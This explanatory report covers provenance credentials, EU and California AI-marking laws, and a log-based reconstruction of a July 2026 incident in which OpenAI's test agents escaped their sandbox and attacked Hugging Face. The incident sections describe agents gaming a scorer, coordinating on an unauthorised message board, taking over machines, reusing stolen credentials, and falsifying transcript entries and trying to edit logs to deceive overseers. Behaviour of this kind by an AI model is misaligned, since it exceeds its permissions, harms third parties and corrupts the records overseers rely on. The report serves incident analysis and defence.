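Most reasons for a missing credential are innocent. The camera may be too old to add one, a messaging service may have removed it, or the photographer may have switched the feature off for privacy. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, and warns against assuming anything from their absence alone.

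How much the absence reveals depends on how many honest pictures have credentials. Take 10,000 pictures sent to the insurer, of which 100 are fake and have no credentials:

| Share of honest pictures with credentials | Honest pictures without | Fake pictures without | Chance that a picture without credentials is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,405 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 95% | 495 | 100 | 16.8% |

The figures are assumed. In the first row, a missing credential raises the probability of fraud only from 1% to 1.1%. Even when nearly all honest pictures have credentials, an insurer that rejected every picture without them would turn away about five honest customers for each fraudster.

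An AI-generated picture can also carry a valid credential, because a generator can add a manifest that identifies its output as AI-generated. An agent that accepts any file with a valid credential would accept that picture, even though it did not come from a camera.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' audio, image, video and text output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. Users of these systems must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* reports. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking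 duty.

*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that the Commission published a voluntary code setting out practical steps on 10 June. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that the code does not prescribe a single marking technique. A company can therefore follow the code without making its marks readable by every other company's software.

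California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same August day, and Senate Bill 1000 changed parts of it from 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act now covers any generative system that is publicly accessible in California, where before it covered only those with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label.

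California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) adds duties for companies further along the chain:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Online platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, tell users about it, and do not knowingly remove it where this is technically feasible |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Do not knowingly offer systems that leave out the disclosures |
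| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Include a hidden disclosure by default where technically feasible |

Providers, platforms and device makers face a $5,000 penalty per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the laws signed in September. The ban gives honest companies a reason to preserve the marks, but is unlikely to deter someone already committing insurance fraud.

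Neither Article 50 nor Assembly Bill 853 treats software agents as intended readers. The EU's Article 50 requires machine-readable marks but does not require software to check them, and it requires notices only for natural persons. The California bill refers to "users" and defines a visible disclosure as one a natural person can easily perceive. An insurer can therefore let an agent ignore every mark without breaking either law.

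California's verification tools come closest to serving agents. Each provider must offer a free tool that determines whether its system created or altered a file, and people must be able to use it without visiting the provider's website. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes the original requirement as support for an application programming interface, which lets one program call another. An insurer's agent could submit the pallet photograph through such an interface.

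A provider's tool would cover only that provider's images. If it finds no mark, another company's system may still have made the picture, so the agent would have to send a customer's photograph to many tools. Providers may also restrict access to prevent misuse, such as a forger testing altered copies, but this could block an agent that checks thousands of honest claims.

In California, the duties also do not cover text, so an AI-written email announcing new bank details needs no hidden disclosure. Under the EU's rule the email may need a mark, but the insurer's or the company's agent would have to know how to detect it, and the supplier's genuine email might also contain one if the supplier wrote it with AI.

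## Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 from logs

A credential or watermark can help someone decide whether to rely on a file, but once agents have done damage, investigators have to reconstruct what happened from whatever records exist. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators had to do this on a large scale.

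OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found each other through a shared software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

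### How two companies found that they had the same case

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. The company had more than 17,000 logged events and could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

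On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of these credentials after the attack. It had also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI's technical report describes these matches as the evidence that linked the two cases.

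An earlier alert, on 27 June, led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI had the evidence in its records almost two weeks before the attack, but the people in charge of incident response did not learn how significant it was.

### What each set of records could show

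Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the attack on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, which it sorted into about 6,280 clusters. Investigators recovered records of many of these actions from a machine outside Hugging Face that the agents had taken over and used as a base.

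The total includes actions outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 3,779 of the actions to 9 July, when the agents were still escaping from OpenAI's test environment. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Traffic on the agents' message board also peaked that day. Those messages came from OpenAI's systems, so the two sets of records support each other.

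Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

Outsiders also found evidence on public websites. The security company HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of 544 files from two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes the repositories, and SC World gives the same account. In September, three engineers from the startup Parse and five other researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They had found almost a million shortened web links in which the agents had stored pieces of code, and had reassembled more than 80,000 scripts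 and other payloads from those pieces.

| Investigators | Records | What the records could establish | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs and those on the machine the agents had taken over | Which of its systems and credentials the attackers reached, and when | Who ran the agents, until OpenAI's records supplied the link |
| OpenAI | Internal logs, preserved files, records of test runs | Which models took part, and how they got out | Whether outsiders would reach the same conclusions from the full records |
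| Wijk and colleagues | Message board and transcripts | Who communicated with whom, and the reasons the agents gave | Exact times of actions; the extent of the damage, which was outside their remit |
| HiddenLayer | Files from public repositories | Which tools and stolen files the agents uploaded in under nine hours | About 92% of a campaign that lasted some 108 hours |
| Swarm traces | Public web links | What code the agents prepared | Which scripts ran, and which of those worked |

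### Code that may never have run

Hugging Face confirmed that the scripts in the September study matched material from its own investigation, so they are very probably genuine. A script shows what an agent set out to do, but the agent may never have run it or may have received an error message. For example, the study reports that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack, while DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* says it is unclear whether the attempts to search and download messages succeeded.

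OpenAI's technical report partly fills this gap by listing Hugging Face's messaging platform among the services its research model accessed. This is evidence that agents accessed the platform, but not that they read or copied any particular message.

In another case, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's internal storage with their own version. OpenAI confirmed that the replacement had worked but found no evidence that another system had downloaded or run the agents' version. The strength of the second finding depends on how completely OpenAI logged downloads.

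The files that HiddenLayer recovered include both tools and the output of commands. The output is better evidence than the tools that something ran, although an agent could invent it. HiddenLayer found nothing in the files to show whether the attack came from agents cheating on a test or from an attacker with much broader aims.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concludes in its timeline that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

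An AI analyst tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, so the two explanations overlap. It tagged the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags in detail.

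An agent's written reasoning is a self-report, which is normally the weakest kind of record. In this case it may have been more trustworthy than the record of actions, because the agents often discussed disguising their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning.

### Matching names to agents

The agents chose their own names on the message board. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a joint project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

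The team established who had written a message by looking for the transcript in which an agent posted it. They tested this on 100 randomly chosen messages and estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. The transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity because many were missing short stretches. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the team reconstructed approximate times.

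OpenAI's method of selecting transcripts also affected which agents appeared in them. The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that read the board but stayed out of the attack could easily be missing. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by searching for use of the board, whether or not the agent had attacked anything.

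OpenAI's own logs had a related weakness before the attack. Until early July, many of its research runs used the same credential for the shared software service, so a log that recorded only the credential could not show which agent had used it.

### AI analysts reading AI transcripts

The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, so people could read only a small part of them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were studying. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, the team could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

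Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the logs because they contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A company that expects to investigate its agents should therefore test in advance whether its chosen model can process such logs without blocking them.

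### False entries in the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but subtler falsifications would have been harder to find. The agents said they were trying to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts.

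OpenAI states in its report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two reports may refer to different logs or different attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

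An agent's account of its own actions therefore needs a second record, made by a system the agent cannot influence. A network gateway can log what an agent sent, and the receiving server can log what arrived. Some of the agents noticed that they could edit logs on their own machines, but correctly concluded that those logs were not the official record.

Agents may gain access to a record that was initially out of their reach. By 13 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the service that hosted their message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents a week later. Wijk and colleagues saw attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, though they cannot rule it out.

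### A log of three linked entries

In a tamper-evident log with linked entries, the software calculates each hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

```
h(i) = H(h(i-1), m(i))
```

Here `m(i)` is the text of entry *i*, `H` is the hash function, and `h(0)` is a fixed starting value. For the invoice agents, a log could look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the much longer real ones:

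```

h(0) = 0000
m(1)  bookkeeping agent opens vendor file             h(1) = 7c1e
m(2)  bookkeeping agent changes account to ...4471    h(2) = a94b
m(3)  payment agent sends €4,800 to ...4471           h(3) = 03d8
```

Suppose the thief gets access to the log and changes the account in entry 2 to the supplier's real one, ending in 9023. An auditor who recalculates `h(2)` gets 5f20 instead of a94b. She then knows that someone changed the entry or its hash, but she can't recover the original entry from the log.

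The thief could also replace the stored `h(2)` with 5f20. The mismatch then moves to entry 3, because `h(3)` depends on `h(2)`. If he recalculates `h(3)` as well, the log is consistent again but ends in e6b7 instead of 03d8. The auditor can detect this only if someone has kept a copy of 03d8 where the thief can't change it. With that copy, the auditor could also detect the deletion of entry 3, which would leave a shorter but consistent log.

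The company should therefore send its latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. If it sends one every ten minutes, an attacker has at most ten minutes to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed. The outside party learns nothing about the invoices, since it receives only hashes.

A linked log, like an attested log, does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The hashes would still be consistent if the software had never logged the payment.

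This limit applies to the OpenAI transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had changed its transcript afterwards, so the false entries they saw were false when written. Linking the entries would have preserved the false ones. To detect them, an investigator has to compare the transcript with an independent record, such as the bank's log of the payment order it received.

### From what happened to what caused it

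Even a complete and accurate log does not show which action caused the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction can reverse the failure. In the invoice case, the payment agent could have prevented the loss by holding the payment, and the bookkeeping agent could have prevented it earlier by refusing the new account. The mail-reading agent acted earlier still, but it copied the account number accurately. Whether it made an error depends on whether the company expected it to add an origin label.

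Tests of automated failure attribution usually measure two kinds of accuracy, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. Agent accuracy is the share of cases in which a method identifies the agent at fault, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step of the mistake. If the bookkeeping agent acts at steps 2 and 5 and makes its mistake at step 5, a method that picks step 2 has the right agent but the wrong step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports how often a method comes within a fixed number of steps of the correct one.

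On Who&When, a common benchmark, the best accuracy at its launch in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step where it occurred. Newer methods do better, with DCFA raising step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier ones. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which reports the best step accuracy in its own comparison, still finds all methods markedly worse at identifying the step than the agent. A company can use such a method to decide where to look first, but it isn't accurate enough to assign blame.

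The Hugging Face attack may not have had a decisive error in this sense. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine it was running on, and a second agent did the same independently that night. An agent posted Hugging Face credentials to the board the next day, but these were already public, so another agent could have found them. Correcting any one of these actions might have made no difference.

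The test conditions may explain more than any single agent's actions. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, though very difficult tasks may also have kept agents running longer, giving them more time to find it.

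When OpenAI also tested agents with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Rerunning the test under different conditions gives better evidence of cause than rereading transcripts. However, OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, calls the experiments preliminary, and has an interest in showing that its products are safer than the setup that failed.

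### Legal duties to keep logs, and to delete them

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the provider and the organisation using the system monitor it. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

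The Act's "high-risk" category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it probably would not include the three invoice agents. The Act exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, which would probably include tests like OpenAI's. Article 12 does not specifically require logs to be tamper-evident or protected from edits by the agent, so it omits the protections that mattered most in this case.

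A detailed log can also conflict with privacy. A full transcript contains everything the agent read, which may include names, bank details and private emails. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. But deleting an entry from a linked log makes it impossible to recalculate that entry's hash.

One solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the log:

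```
m(i) = time, agent, H(r(i), text(i))
```

The software stores the random number `r(i)` with the text, and the log can still pass its checks after the company deletes both. If the hash didn't include the random number, someone could recover a deleted account number by hashing every possible account number until one matched.

After deleting an entry's text, the company can prove that the entry existed but not what it contained. It therefore has to keep the text for as long as a fraud might go undetected. In the invoice example, that was weeks. In the Hugging Face case, the Parse engineers found the links two months after the attack, and OpenAI said in September that it would take months to verify all the incidents and notify everyone affected. If a company deletes its logs after six months, they might be gone before an outsider knows to ask for them.

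Publishing evidence raises the same conflict. The September researchers removed credentials and personal data from their dataset, along with usernames, repository names and some technical details at Hugging Face's request. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted, but readers cannot check this without the transcripts.
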